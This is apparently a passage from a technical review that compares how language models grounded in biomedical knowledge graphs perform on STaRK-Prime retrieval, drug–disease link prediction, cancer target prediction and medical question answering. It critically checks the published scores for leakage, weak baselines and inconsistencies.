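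Clemedtson and Shi measured the effect of the blocking on a tenth of the validation questions, about 224. With all the training data, it changed Hit@1 by one question (44.2% against 43.8%) but raised Recall@20 from 69.8% to 75.9%. It raised Hit@1 from 35.7% to 41.1% with a tenth of the training data, and from 0% to 14.7% without fine-tuning. The last gain is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt left out the schema and the model had to guess the names of the graph's relations.

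The model that picks the answers, based on Llama 3.1 8B, raised Hit@1 on the test set from 52.1% to 63.7%, but raised Recall@20 only from 75.5% to 76.4%. This model can reorder what the queries found but can't add to it, so almost a quarter of the right answers were still missing from the top 20.

### Scores with and without training on STaRK

The table separates systems trained on STaRK's questions from those that use language models or search methods as released. All scores are percentages on the synthetic test questions.

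| System | Trained on STaRK | Hit@1 | Recall@20 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mFAR, a text retriever | Yes | 40.0 | 72.6 | 52.0 |
| GraphFlow, an agent that follows paths | Yes | 51.4 | 79.7 | 61.4 |
| GraphRAFT without its second model | Yes | 52.1 | 75.5 | 60.7 |
| GraphRAFT, complete | Yes | 63.7 | 76.4 | 69.0 |
| GRASP | Yes | 77.3 | 92.0 | 83.7 |
| BM25, a keyword search | No | 12.8 | 31.3 | 19.8 |
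| Think-on-Graph with GPT-4o | No | 16.7 | 54.4 | 27.0 |
| AF-Retriever | No | 46.2 | 51.2 | 54.0 |
| ARK with GPT-5.2 | No | 50.6 | 70.0 | 59.6 |
| Agent with graph files, GPT-6-Luna | No | 63.8 | 78.9 | 70.4 |
| Agent with graph files, GPT-6-Astra | No | 74.5 | 86.1 | 79.1 |

A pipeline built on G-Retriever, which encodes part of the graph with a GNN, has a published Hit@1 of 32%, half that of GraphRAFT. The table leaves out DotRAG, which Moore and colleagues tested only on a cut-down graph.

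GRASP combines a graph search with a text search. A small language model turns the question into a search plan, and a program compiles the plan into one Cypher query. Separately, mFAR ranks the nodes by their text. The system merges the two rankings, and a fine-tuned model reorders the top 50 candidates. Tao and colleagues trained the planning model first on 500 example plans written by a larger model, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded plans likely to improve the merged ranking.

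The best agent without any training on STaRK is the one that Bai and colleagues gave the whole graph as files. Run on GPT-6-Astra, it ranked a right answer first for 74.5% of the questions and lower in its list for 58% of the rest, so the list contained a right answer for about 89% of the questions. The revised GRASP ranks a right answer first more often than the agent, by 2.8 points or 78 questions. That gap is larger than the choice of test questions would normally produce, though both scores come from single runs. Bai and colleagues describe their agent as better than every trained system, but they compared it with an earlier version of GRASP, which scored 67.8%.

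GRASP and the agent also suit different users. GRASP answers in about 2.5 seconds, but training it took thousands of questions with known answers, which a hospital or company with its own graph rarely has. The agent needs no such questions, although Bai and colleagues used STaRK's validation questions to choose the wording of its prompt. Across the three STaRK tests, the agent took a median of 139 seconds and cost an average of 42 cents per question with GPT-6-Astra. With the weaker GPT-6-Luna, it cost half a cent.

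The file-reading agent, running on GPT-6-Luna, beat ARK by 13 points, but ARK ran on an older model. When GPT-6-Luna used ready-made tools based on ARK's, it scored only 3.2 points lower than when it read the files. If that gap holds on the full test, about ten of the 13 points come from other differences, mainly the newer model and the software that runs it.

Comparisons with published baselines also call for caution, because Think-on-Graph has at least four different Hit@1 scores on STaRK-Prime. Tao and colleagues quote 6.1%, and Bai and colleagues quote 13.2% with GPT-4. Polonuer and colleagues quote 16.7% with GPT-4o and 21.9% with Llama 3, although Llama 3 is the weaker model. Each team took its figures from someone else's adaptation of the method to STaRK. Using the lowest figure as the baseline instead of the highest would make a new method's reported gain almost 16 points larger.

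### Why searching the relations helps so much

Removing the tool that lists a node's neighbours lowered ARK's Hit@1 from 49.2% to 23.1% and its Recall@20 from 73.3% to 40.5% on a random tenth of the test questions. The tool lets the agent ask for one type of relation or node at a time, and removing only that filter lowered Hit@1 by 7 points. PrimeKG has so many kinds of edge that an agent without the filter easily ends up in irrelevant parts of the graph.

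Bai and colleagues' experiments show where this help goes. They first had GPT-6-Luna answer the questions from memory, then compared agents with and without the graph's edges on the questions it had got right and wrong:

| Questions in the subset | Agent without edges | Agent with edges |
|---|---|---|
| 57 that the model answered from memory | 86.0% | 94.7% |
| 223 that it did not | 28.3% | 63.2% |

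The edges added almost 9 points on the first group, which has only five questions, and 35 points on the second. The difference is some of the clearest evidence that relations from a graph help most with facts the model can't recall.

The size of the gain also reflects how Wu and colleagues made the questions. Each question began as a search of the graph, so an agent that can follow edges only has to work out that search, run it to get a list containing every right answer, and check the descriptions of the nodes on the list. GPT-6-Luna classified 43% of the Prime questions as answerable without reading the descriptions at all. Keyword search is at a disadvantage on these questions because, for example, a drug's description rarely lists every enzyme that breaks it down.

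Training on STaRK also helps because the same 28 templates produced the training and test questions. With an average of about 220 training questions per template, a model can learn which kinds of path the test uses. GRASP's planning model seems to have learned this to some extent. Reinforcement learning raised the share of its plans with two or more steps from 35% to 54%, and Hit@1, measured before the final reordering, rose from 50.4% to 62.0%. Tao and colleagues attribute about 3 points of that gain to the shift towards longer plans and the rest to better plans of each length. Some of the improvement would probably carry over to other questions about PrimeKG, but no one has measured how much.

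A system can also use the graph's relations without writing a query. GRASP scored 66.5% with only its graph search, 65.4% with only its text search, and 77.3% with both. The text search also draws on the graph, because mFAR's text for each node includes the names of entities up to two steps away, and the model that reorders the candidates reads lists of neighbours. These results suggest that relations written out as text worked about as well as a database query, and that the two methods found different answers.

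### Questions written by people

Wu and colleagues also recruited 31 people to write questions for the three tests, and 98 of these questions are about PrimeKG. The simpler systems do better on them than on the synthetic questions. Hit@1 rises from 12.8% to 22.4% for BM25, a keyword search, and from 46.2% to 57.1% for AF-Retriever, in which a language model writes a graph query and combines the results with a vector search. AF-Retriever's lead over BM25 is about the same on both sets, 33 and 35 points, which suggests that the benefit of graph access doesn't depend on the templates alone. But with 98 questions, the 95% confidence interval for AF-Retriever's score is about 47% to 66%, and some of its lead comes from the language model that reorders its candidates.

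Tao and colleagues report that GRASP scores 77.5% on the human-written questions, with a Hit@5 of 92.1%, and conclude that its gains carry over to them. But there are only 98 human-written questions, and neither score is possible with that number. For example, 75 right answers would give 76.5% and 76 would give 77.6%. Both scores do fit 280 questions (217 and 258 right), which is the size of STaRK's official 10% sample of synthetic test questions. Their results on shopping and academic papers likewise fit the synthetic samples of 164 and 266 questions but not the human-written sets of 81 and 84. They probably tested GRASP on the wrong file and compared it with other systems' scores on the human-written questions.

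The other leading scores in the table, including those for GraphRAFT, ARK and the file-reading agent, are for synthetic questions only, so it is still unknown how well the best systems handle the human-written ones.

Even those 98 questions only partly represent what people ask. The writers followed detailed instructions on a platform built for the task, and every question has an answer in the graph, whereas real questions may not. Some of the human-written questions need little from the graph. One asks for the name of a condition in which bone dies because its blood supply is compromised, often after steroid use. A current language model could probably answer "osteonecrosis" without the graph.

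The synthetic questions can also have answer keys that a specialist would dispute. One question that Bai and colleagues examined asks which genes are "expressed exclusively in the pericardium", the sac around the heart, and not in two regions of the thalamus, a part of the brain. PrimeKG links 13 genes to the pericardium, and nine of those are also active in the thalamus. Of the remaining four, only ADH1B has an edge marking it as inactive there, so only ADH1B is scored as correct. The graph has no information on whether the other three are active in the thalamus. An agent with ready-made graph tools returned all four genes with ADH1B third and scored zero on Hit@1.

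ADH1B is also a poor answer to the question as worded, because it makes an enzyme that breaks down alcohol in the liver.

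## Results when the task is to predict drug, disease and target links

The answers to the STaRK questions are already in PrimeKG, whereas in link prediction a system must infer a missing fact, for example that a drug approved for one cancer might also treat another. GNNs can do this too, so published tests compare them with grounded and ungrounded language models. In these tests, graph facts help most when the language model has not been trained on the task. Once developers fine-tune the model, the graph usually adds little, and on some tests a GNN does as well or better.

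### How K-Paths selects its evidence

K-Paths gives a language model two names and asks how they are related. The *K-Paths* researchers, most of them at Brown University, used three test sets:

| Test set | Question | Possible answers | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PharmacotherapyDB | What does this drug do for this disease? | Alters the disease, relieves symptoms, or neither | 252 |
| DDInter | How severe is the interaction between these drugs? | Minor, moderate or major | about 19,400 |
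| DrugBank | What kind of interaction do these drugs have? | 86 types | 31,984 |

The system first adds the links from the training set to Hetionet. It then searches for paths of up to three steps with Yen's algorithm, which finds the shortest path between two nodes, then blocks parts of it and searches for the next shortest. Many paths follow the same pattern, because a drug often binds several genes linked to the same disease, so a filter keeps only one path for each sequence of relations. For example, if it keeps "quetiapine binds HTR1A, and HTR1A associates with bipolar disorder", it drops all other paths that go from "binds" to "associates". The system writes up to 10 of the remaining paths as sentences and adds them to the question.

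Removing the filter lowered validation F1 by 7.0 points on DDInter and 4.3 on DrugBank. But with the filter, the model receives the same evidence for a drug that shares ten genes with a disease as for a drug that shares one.

Every test pair includes at least one drug or disease that appears in no training pair. Most of these drugs and diseases still have a node in Hetionet, with their genes and side effects, so "unseen" means only that the training pairs contain no example of how they interact. When the graph contains only one member of a pair, as with 28% of the DDInter pairs, the system supplies that node's neighbours instead of paths between the two.

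### Prompted models with and without the paths

The researchers first prompted two sizes of Llama 3.1 without training them. Each model received either the two names alone, the names with a short written definition of each, or the names with the paths. These are the macro F1 scores:

| Model and input | PharmacotherapyDB | DDInter | DrugBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, names only | 51.91 | 33.34 | 0.65 |
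| Llama 3.1 8B, definitions | 51.70 | 33.46 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, paths | 64.36 | 46.76 | 40.46 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, names only | 59.00 | 40.01 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, definitions | 61.14 | 37.07 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, paths | 67.46 | 46.19 | 46.91 |

The paths raised every score. On PharmacotherapyDB, they took the smaller model from 146 right answers out of 252 to 175, and its F1 rose by 12.45 points. With paths, it also beat the larger model without them. Definitions made little difference, so a longer prompt doesn't explain the gain. (The abstract swaps the larger model's two gains. It gained 8.46 points on PharmacotherapyDB and 6.18 on DDInter.)

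In one example, the model was asked whether vincristine, a chemotherapy drug, is used for muscle cancer. It wrongly answered no, both with the names alone and with the definitions. The definition mentioned leukaemia and lymphoma but no link to muscle cancer. The model answered correctly when given the paths, two of which connected the drug to the disease. In one, vincristine treats kidney cancer, which resembles muscle cancer. In the other, vincristine lowers the activity of TP53, a gene associated with muscle cancer.

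### What the model without paths was missing

Some of the gain comes from information about how the test words its answers rather than from medical knowledge. The DrugBank prompt doesn't list the 86 possible answers, because the model did better without the list in early trials. A model given only two drug names therefore has to guess the wording of one of the 86 types. Paths through the training links provide examples of that wording, such as that one drug decreases the excretion rate of another.

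The scoring rule makes it hard to see how badly the bare model failed, because the researchers' program records the most common label in the training set whenever it cannot match an answer to a label. On DrugBank, Llama 3.1 8B given only names had an accuracy of 31.36% and an F1 of 0.65. Always choosing the most common label would give an F1 of roughly 0.55, so we can't tell from the rise from 0.65 to 40.46 how much pharmacology the graph supplied. A fairer baseline would give the bare model the labels and a few solved examples from the training set.

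Counting answers that match no label as wrong can distort the baseline in the other direction. *DrugReason* (2026) uses the same three datasets and fine-tunes two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, on definitions, K-Paths paths and explanations written by GPT-4o. The abstract describes improvements over strong baselines, but on DDInter the baseline with names only got 0.20% with Llama and 3.34% with Qwen. Guessing among the three severity levels would get about 33%, so most of the baseline's answers probably matched no label. The full system got 60.00% with Llama and 72.00% with Qwen. The first score is below, and the second slightly above, the 69.09% that bare Llama 3.1 8B got in the K-Paths test. That model did hardly better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.04.

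PharmacotherapyDB gives the most believable comparison of the three, because the prompt lists the possible answers and the bare model's kappa of 0.35 shows that it already knew something about the subject. *DrugReason* reports an accuracy on this dataset of 43.25% with names only and 68.25% for the full system with Llama. Both figures fit a test of 252 pairs, the same size as the one in K-Paths. If it is the same test, the trained 3B system got 172 pairs right, three fewer than the untrained 8B model that was given the paths.

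### Answers that may have stayed in the graph

PharmacotherapyDB has a further problem when the graph is Hetionet, because the same research group made both and used the database for Hetionet's treatment edges. Hetionet's 755 "treats" edges and 390 "palliates" edges add up to 1,145, the number of treatments in the database. Hetionet therefore already contains the answer to every PharmacotherapyDB question whose answer is a treatment.

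Before each search, *K-Paths* deletes the direct link between the two entities in the question. The paper doesn't mention deleting an unseen drug's other treatment links, which are the answers to other test questions. If those links stayed, a path such as the one through kidney cancer could include a test answer.

The published graph sizes raise the same concern. At test time, the graph for PharmacotherapyDB had 1,690,945 edges, 252 more than the researchers' version of Hetionet, and 252 is also the number of test pairs. For DrugBank the difference is 31,984, which again equals the number of test pairs. The counts may only include the test questions, but if the program searched a graph that held the labelled test pairs, deleting one link per question would have left the answers to all the other questions in the graph. Repeating the test after deleting every such link of the unseen drugs and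 diseases would settle the matter.

### Fine-tuned models against GNNs

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the training pairs, once with definitions and once with paths. They compared it with two GNNs. R-GCN is a standard network that handles each type of relation separately. EmerGNN, which its developers designed to predict the interactions of new drugs, passes information along the paths between two drugs and also uses their chemical structure. Each cell gives accuracy, then macro F1:

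| Trained model | PharmacotherapyDB | DDInter | DrugBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, definitions | 81.75 / 79.91 | 82.36 / 67.96 | 73.22 / 68.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, paths | 78.57 / 76.71 | 80.55 / 68.63 | 71.83 / 65.57 |
| EmerGNN, whole graph | 71.43 / 68.41 | 84.26 / 68.00 | 71.04 / 59.42 |
| EmerGNN, K-Paths subgraph | 71.03 / 68.12 | 84.53 / 68.85 | 68.98 / 59.06 |
| R-GCN, whole graph | 61.11 / 60.08 | 72.01 / 51.47 | 29.98 / 15.49 |

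Fine-tuning removed the large advantage that graph paths had over definitions in the prompted test, and reversed their order on two of the three datasets. On PharmacotherapyDB, the model with definitions gained 28 F1 points from training and finished ahead of the model with paths by eight pairs out of 252. On DDInter, the two models were less than one F1 point apart, and on DrugBank the model with definitions led by 2.6 points.

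Neither the main results nor the appendix includes a model fine-tuned on the names alone, so it is unclear whether adding the definitions or the paths to the training helped. Some definitions may also help by giving away the answer rather than by improving reasoning, because those for drugs come from DrugBank and can name the diseases a drug treats, as the one for vincristine does.

Whether fine-tuned Llama beats EmerGNN, a graph neural network, depends on the test. Llama led by 8 to 11 points of F1 on PharmacotherapyDB, but EmerGNN was not designed for that test, since a disease has no chemical structure. On DDInter, EmerGNN had the best accuracy, 84.53% against 82.36%, and F1 was nearly tied. On DrugBank, Llama led by about 9 points of F1 but only 2 of accuracy, so most of its advantage was on the rarer types of interaction.

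In another DrugBank split, both drugs in a test pair could appear in training. On this split, EmerGNN outperformed Llama in both accuracy (97.40% against 93.58%) and F1 (94.25 against 91.71). Llama's advantage on DrugBank therefore appeared only with drugs left out of the training pairs. Llama's pretraining text probably covered many of those drugs, and EmerGNN had no such source.

Computing requirements are seldom a good reason to leave out a GNN. Training Llama took up to a day on eight high-end graphics processors. Restricting EmerGNN to the edges that K-Paths selected cut its training time on DDInter from 606 to 102 seconds per pass through the data, without lowering its scores. *Pharmacology Knowledge Graphs* reports that a GNN needing 353 MB of graphics memory achieved about 95% of the performance of one that needed 36.8 GB. Removing the part that encoded chemical structure improved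 its PR-AUC.

### A language model that reorders a GNN's candidates

Some systems combine the two kinds of model. In *DrKGC* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a graph-trained model ranks every possible answer to a question such as which drug treats a given disease, and the system keeps the top 20. It then uses shortest paths and rules learned from the graph to collect a small subgraph that connects these candidates to the disease. A second GNN turns the subgraph into vectors, and a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B uses the candidates' names and vectors to pick the answer.

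Xiao and colleagues tested the system on two biomedical graphs, PrimeKG and the smaller PharmKG, which covers genes, diseases and chemicals. For PrimeKG, they took the 9,388 indication edges, held out 500 for testing, and added edges that link drugs, proteins and diseases. R-GCN supplied the 20 candidates on PrimeKG, and HRGAT, another GNN, supplied them on PharmKG.

| System | PrimeKG MRR | PrimeKG Hits@1 | PharmKG MRR | PharmKG Hits@1 |
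|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.281 | 0.194 | 0.091 | 0.034 |
| R-GCN | 0.640 | 0.569 | 0.067 | 0.027 |
| HRGAT | 0.443 | 0.347 | 0.154 | 0.075 |
| DrKGC without graph vectors | 0.619 | 0.510 | 0.260 | 0.174 |
| DrKGC | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.266 | 0.183 |

On PrimeKG, the complete system improved on R-GCN by only 0.018 in MRR and 2.3 points in Hits@1. Without the graph vectors, the language model did worse than R-GCN alone. The right answer was first in 56.9% of the lists the model received, but in 51.0% after it made its choice.

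The results on PharmKG were the opposite. HRGAT ranked the right answer first only 7.5% of the time, and the language model more than doubled that even without the vectors. A language model seems to improve weak rankings but add little to strong ones. Some of the contrast may also come from tuning, because Xiao and colleagues ran and tuned the PrimeKG baselines themselves but copied the PharmKG baseline results from an earlier paper. R-GCN was the best baseline on PrimeKG but one of the worst on PharmKG, which is consistent with this explanation.

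The PrimeKG test uses a random split in which every test drug and disease also appears in training, the easiest of the three kinds of split. Most of the indications are established uses that a language model could have read about. As evidence that the system can suggest new uses, Xiao and colleagues listed its top 10 new predictions for breast cancer and found a registered trial or a published article for all ten. The list includes vitamin A and troglitazone, a diabetes drug that regulators have withdrawn. A registered trial shows that someone thought the drug worth testing, and many drugs have been the subject of some article about a disease as common as breast cancer. Looking up ten randomly chosen drugs in the same way would provide a baseline for comparison.

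### How much of DrugKLM's recall comes from the prompt

A better prompt can produce a larger gain than a graph. In *Large Language Models Meet Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Mechanistically Grounded Therapeutic Prioritization*, Wei, Day and colleagues (2026), a team based mainly at the US National Institutes of Health, present a drug-repurposing system called DrugKLM. They measured how many of PharmacotherapyDB's 1,145 known treatments for 91 diseases each part of the system could find:

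| Source of the candidate drugs | Recall |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, one prompt | 14.15% |
| GPT-4, two-step prompt | 60.26% |
| Graph embedding trained on PrimeKG | 57.03% |
| The same, with edges weighted by published evidence | 62.18% |
| Both graph embeddings | 67.86% |
| Full system: two-step prompt and both embeddings | 81.05% |

The two-step prompt first asks the model for the biological mechanisms behind a disease, then for drugs that act on each one. This prompt added 46 points without using a graph, and adding the two graph embeddings brought another 21. Comparing only the first and last rows would attribute the full 67-point gain to combining a language model with a knowledge graph, although more than two-thirds of it came from the prompt. The language model added 13 points to the result from the two graph embeddings alone.

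These percentages are a poor measure of the lists' quality, because the full system pools candidates from its three sources, and pooling can't lower recall. The lists are also long. Each graph embedding returns 100 drugs per disease, and the second step of the prompt asks for up to 50 drugs per mechanism. PharmacotherapyDB has an average of 12.6 treatments per disease, so a list of 100 drugs with a recall of 57% contains about seven known treatments, a precision of about 7%. If the pooled list had 250 different drugs, its precision would be about 4%.

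Some of the remaining drugs could be good candidates that nobody has tested, and repurposing aims to find those, so it is reasonable to measure recall first. But recall at different list lengths can't show which source is better. The single prompt probably returned far fewer drugs than the two-step one, so some of the 46-point gain may be due to list length alone. Comparing recall in the first 20 or 50 drugs from each source would remove this problem.

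Leakage is also likely. Wei and colleagues trained the embeddings on PrimeKG, which includes indication edges, and describe no step that removes the test treatments. Many of the predicted treatments may therefore have been in the training data. Checking them against PrimeKG's indication edges would show how many.

The comparison with a GNN uses a smaller test. TxGNN, a GNN from Zitnik's laboratory, ranks drugs for diseases, including those with few or no treatments. Wei and colleagues couldn't obtain its trained weights, so they looked up 13 diseases in its web interface. DrugKLM's recall on these was 78.47% and TxGNN's was 61.24%. Ten of the 13 diseases are cancers, which have a large literature that a language model could have learned from. TxGNN's developers intended it for rare diseases, where the result might be different. Wei and colleagues also don't report a common list length for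 the two recall figures.

The evidence about the top of the ranking is more useful to someone choosing drugs to test. DrugKLM pools the candidates and scores each from 0 to 100, using evidence from the graph, the literature, drug labels and gene-activity data. Clinicians and cancer researchers reviewed the top 30 drugs from DrugKLM and from TxGNN for five cancers, without knowing which system had chosen them. More of DrugKLM's choices had positive clinical or laboratory evidence. This comparison favours systems that use the literature, as DrugKLM does, but it tests what a user would see.

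Wei and colleagues also checked the scores against patient survival. For 12 cancers, they tested whether patients lived longer when their tumours already showed the pattern of gene activity that a drug produces in cells. The patients had not necessarily taken the drug. Higher scores were associated with a lower risk of death, but the correlation was only −0.149 (p = 0.01), so the score accounts for about 2% of the variation in risk rankings. TxGNN's scores did not correlate significantly with risk of death.

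### Predicting a cancer cell's most important genes

The largest effect of fine-tuning is in a test on cancer targets reported in *GALAX* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Its question set, Target-QA, draws on DepMap, a Broad Institute project in which researchers use CRISPR gene editing to disable genes one at a time in cancer cell lines (cancer cells that laboratories can grow indefinitely) and measure how much each loss harms the cells. For each of 363 cell lines, the right answer is the 100 genes whose loss does the most harm. Zhang and colleagues trained on 300 of the lines and tested on the other 63.

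The question names the cell line and its cancer. It lists the ten genes with the most extra copies, the ten most active gene transcripts and the ten most abundant proteins. It also includes proteins that a knowledge graph links to the disease, with their interactions. GALAX answers in three steps:

1. A fine-tuned Llama 3 8B writes a first list of genes.
2. A program builds a small network of proteins, one edge at a time. A GNN trained to tell cancerous from non-cancerous samples estimates how cancer-like the network is after each new edge and after several simulated continuations. The program subtracts points for edges that conflict with the knowledge graph, and keeps an edge only if the total is positive.
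3. A second fine-tuned Llama reads the question with a written version of the network and produces the final list.

The GNN distinguishes only two classes, so its reward doesn't measure whether a network suits lung cancer or breast cancer, or whether its genes are good targets. Zhang and colleagues asked three bioinformaticians and two language models to rate ten of the networks for biological plausibility, and the average rating was 3.76 out of 5. The three bioinformaticians gave the melanoma network 4, 5 and 2. None of the rated networks was random or deliberately wrong, so the average has no baseline.

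These are the percentage scores on all 63 test cell lines. Every system from the fifth row down uses a language model fine-tuned on Target-QA.

| System | Precision | Recall | Hit@5 | Hit@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiomics2Target, a statistical method | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| GAT, a GNN | 0.06 ± 0.00 | 0.06 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 0.71 ± 0.32 | 0.13 ± 0.02 | 0.32 ± 0.55 | 0.21 ± 0.37 |
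| Llama 3 8B, prompted, with graph | 1.25 ± 0.32 | 0.29 ± 0.03 | 0.85 ± 0.37 | 1.22 ± 0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 52.50 ± 2.82 | 49.59 ± 4.35 | 88.89 ± 1.68 | 86.93 ± 1.57 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned, with graph | 51.85 ± 2.40 | 49.08 ± 4.02 | 87.94 ± 1.14 | 85.29 ± 1.53 |
| G-Retriever | 47.63 ± 0.04 | 39.29 ± 0.63 | 88.04 ± 0.37 | 85.50 ± 0.46 |
| Reasoning on Graphs | 52.48 ± 1.34 | 47.26 ± 4.45 | 85.93 ± 3.18 | 84.50 ± 3.50 |
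| SubgraphRAG | 52.80 ± 0.44 | 46.17 ± 0.27 | 86.24 ± 1.20 | 84.76 ± 1.67 |
| GNN-RAG | 52.58 ± 1.26 | 47.35 ± 1.90 | 86.56 ± 3.02 | 83.23 ± 2.05 |
| GALAX | 54.72 ± 0.53 | 53.32 ± 0.31 | 92.49 ± 0.48 | 88.15 ± 0.33 |
| GALAX with Qwen2.5 7B | 54.45 ± 1.14 | 54.05 ± 1.01 | 90.79 ± 0.84 | 88.41 ± 1.26 |

Fine-tuning on 300 examples raised Llama's precision from under 1% to 52.5%, while training it only on general biomedical text raised it to 1.8%. Adding the graph facts to the fine-tuned model's question lowered all four scores slightly. The four graph-retrieval systems had lower recall than the fine-tuned model without a graph, and none exceeded its precision by more than 0.3 points. Three of them normally learn from correct reasoning paths, which don't exist for this task. Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT generate some instead, which may have lowered these systems' scores.

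GALAX improved on the fine-tuned model by 2.2 points in precision and 3.7 in recall, but both gains are smaller than the spread in the fine-tuned model's scores between runs. Zhang and colleagues say they used four random seeds, but the reported spreads are consistent with three runs on the same 63 cell lines. For example, GALAX's Hit@10 of 88.10 ± 0.82 on the seven lung cancer lines corresponds to 62, 62 and 61 correct genes out of 70. The ± therefore covers variation between runs, but not the variation that would come from choosing other cell lines. Scores for a single cancer are even weaker evidence, because even the second-largest group, breast cancer, has only six lines.

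Zhang and colleagues don't define Hit@k, and it can't have its usual meaning, because GALAX's Hit@5 is higher than its Hit@10. The figures fit Precision@k, the share of the first k genes that are correct. If so, on average 4.6 of GALAX's first five genes were among the 100 correct genes.

The GNN baseline in the table is too weak to show what a GNN could do. Its precision was 0.06%, whereas choosing 100 of the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes at random would give about 0.5%.

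A more important missing baseline is a program that finds the 100 genes that occur most often in the training answers and gives that same list every time. Cells of nearly every kind depend on certain genes, such as those for the machinery that makes proteins, and these genes probably appear in the answers for most of the cell lines. Several of Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the constant list would do well. When they removed all the gene, transcript and protein measurements, GALAX still had a precision of 37.9%, and 82% of its first five genes were right. When they left whole cancer types out of the training data and tested on those, its precision averaged 49.6%. Fine-tuning may have taught the models mainly these common genes, and comparing their scores with the constant list's would show how much they learned about individual cell lines.

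Zhang and colleagues also deleted parts of the graph to show that GALAX depends on it. Removing 40% of the edges cut recall from 53.3% to 28.7% but left precision at 50.8%. Since every reference answer has 100 genes, these figures imply that GALAX listed about 57 genes per cell line instead of 97. The genes it did list were almost as accurate as before, and the fine-tuned model with graph facts showed much the same pattern. The drop in recall is therefore weak evidence that GALAX was using the deleted facts to choose its genes.

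Without further training, GALAX had a precision of 29.1% on childhood cancers from a separate dataset, compared with 26.1% for the fine-tuned model without a graph. This gain is about the same as on the main test, and fine-tuning again accounts for nearly all of the score. Zhang and colleagues describe a set of 31 cell lines, but the hit scores are consistent with a test on only seven.

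## Results when the model answers medical and biomedical questions

Most tests of grounding on medical questions use multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, many of which a language model can answer from memory. Developers usually report gains, and the largest come from older or smaller models and from questions about facts that few models have learned. Strong models gain little or nothing on standard exam questions.

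Much of this work uses four public question sets. MedQA imitates the US medical licensing exam, and MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams. PubMedQA has questions answered with yes, no or maybe, and BioASQ includes yes-or-no questions that experts write about the biomedical literature.

### Gains that developers report

Soman and colleagues, whose KG-RAG system retrieves facts about a disease from the SPOKE graph, published some of the earliest figures. They tested three models, all now long out of date, on 311 true-or-false questions and 306 multiple-choice questions with five options each. The table gives the share of right answers without and with grounding:

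| Model | True or false | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 89% → 94% | 31% → 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% → 95% | 63% → 79% |
| GPT-4 | 90% → 95% | 68% → 74% |

The 71% boost for Llama 2 reported in the abstract is a rise in accuracy from 31% to 53%, or 22 percentage points. Random guessing would score 20%, so Llama 2 started not far above chance. The multiple-choice questions came from the Monarch Initiative and ROBOKOP, which combine public databases much as SPOKE does, so SPOKE probably contained many of the answers.

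With grounding, GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo (74% against 79%, a gap of about 15 questions out of 306). Soman and colleagues call the difference significant, but their evidence is weak. They drew 1,000 random samples of 150 questions from the same test, scored each sample, and ran a t-test as if the samples were 1,000 separate experiments. With that method, drawing more samples makes any gap look more significant, even though the test has no more questions.

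For the more recent *MedKGent* system, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-32B to extract triples from 10 million PubMed abstracts published between 1975 and 2023. They ran the model 50 times on each abstract and kept only the triples that appeared in at least 60% of the runs. The resulting graph has 156,275 nodes and 2.97 million triples.

They gave facts from this graph to five models on seven multiple-choice question sets, and report that every model improved on every set. On MedQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo improved the most, from 59.9% to 68.3%. If they used all 1,273 questions in the official MedQA test, that is about 107 more right answers, too many to be due to chance. But GPT-3.5 Turbo was already an old model in 2025, and gains on the easier sets were smaller. The PubMedQA gains may also be inflated, because the graph may include triples from the abstracts the questions came from.

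A model can also learn a graph's facts through continued pretraining, which means training it further on text, in this case text written from the graph. In *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models*, Klila, Bannour Souihi and colleagues (2026) tried this with a graph of 3.4 million concepts and 34.2 million relations from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS). They turned the graph into about 100 million words and trained two small, older models on them: BERT, a general model, and BioBERT, which had already learned from biomedical text. Separately, they gave Llama 3 8B facts from the same graph with each question.

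| Model | How it got the graph's facts | PubMedQA (500 questions) | BioASQ (140 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Continued pretraining | 50.7% → 53.0% | 66.6% → 71.6% |
| BioBERT | Continued pretraining | 52.8% → 54.2% | 79.7% → 75.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Grounding | 51.2% → 54.4% | 75.0% → 80.0% |

Klila and colleagues never tried grounding and continued pretraining on the same model, so their conclusion that grounding does as well or better rests on comparing Llama with the two older models. Llama gained 16 correct answers on PubMedQA and 7 on BioASQ. On PubMedQA, always answering "yes" would score at least as high as every model in the table.

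Their main example also shows how a grounded model can give the right answer for a bad reason. Asked whether the drug ibudilast is effective for multiple sclerosis, Llama answered "no" without the graph and "yes", the expected answer, with it. The path it received runs from ibudilast to a node named "CTRP Terminology" and from there to multiple sclerosis. That node stands for a list of terms, so the path shows only that the drug and the disease are on the same list, and a similar path would connect ibudilast to every other disease on it.

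The best-documented gains are for BTE-RAG, the system tested in *Federated knowledge retrieval elevates large language model performance on biomedical benchmarks*. Janet Joy and Andrew Su of Scripps Research built it with a tool that queries 61 biomedical databases as if they were one graph. They made their test questions from DrugMechDB, a curated collection of the steps by which drugs act on diseases.

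On 798 questions about which gene matters most in how a given drug treats a given disease, grounding raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 51.0% to 75.8% and GPT-4o's from 69.8% to 78.6%. Joy and Su report how many answers changed in each direction. Grounding corrected 119 of GPT-4o's answers and made 49 correct ones wrong, about 9% of those it had got right unaided. It corrected 245 of GPT-4o mini's answers and made 47 correct ones wrong. These counts make the gains much easier to judge than the percentages alone, and gains this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

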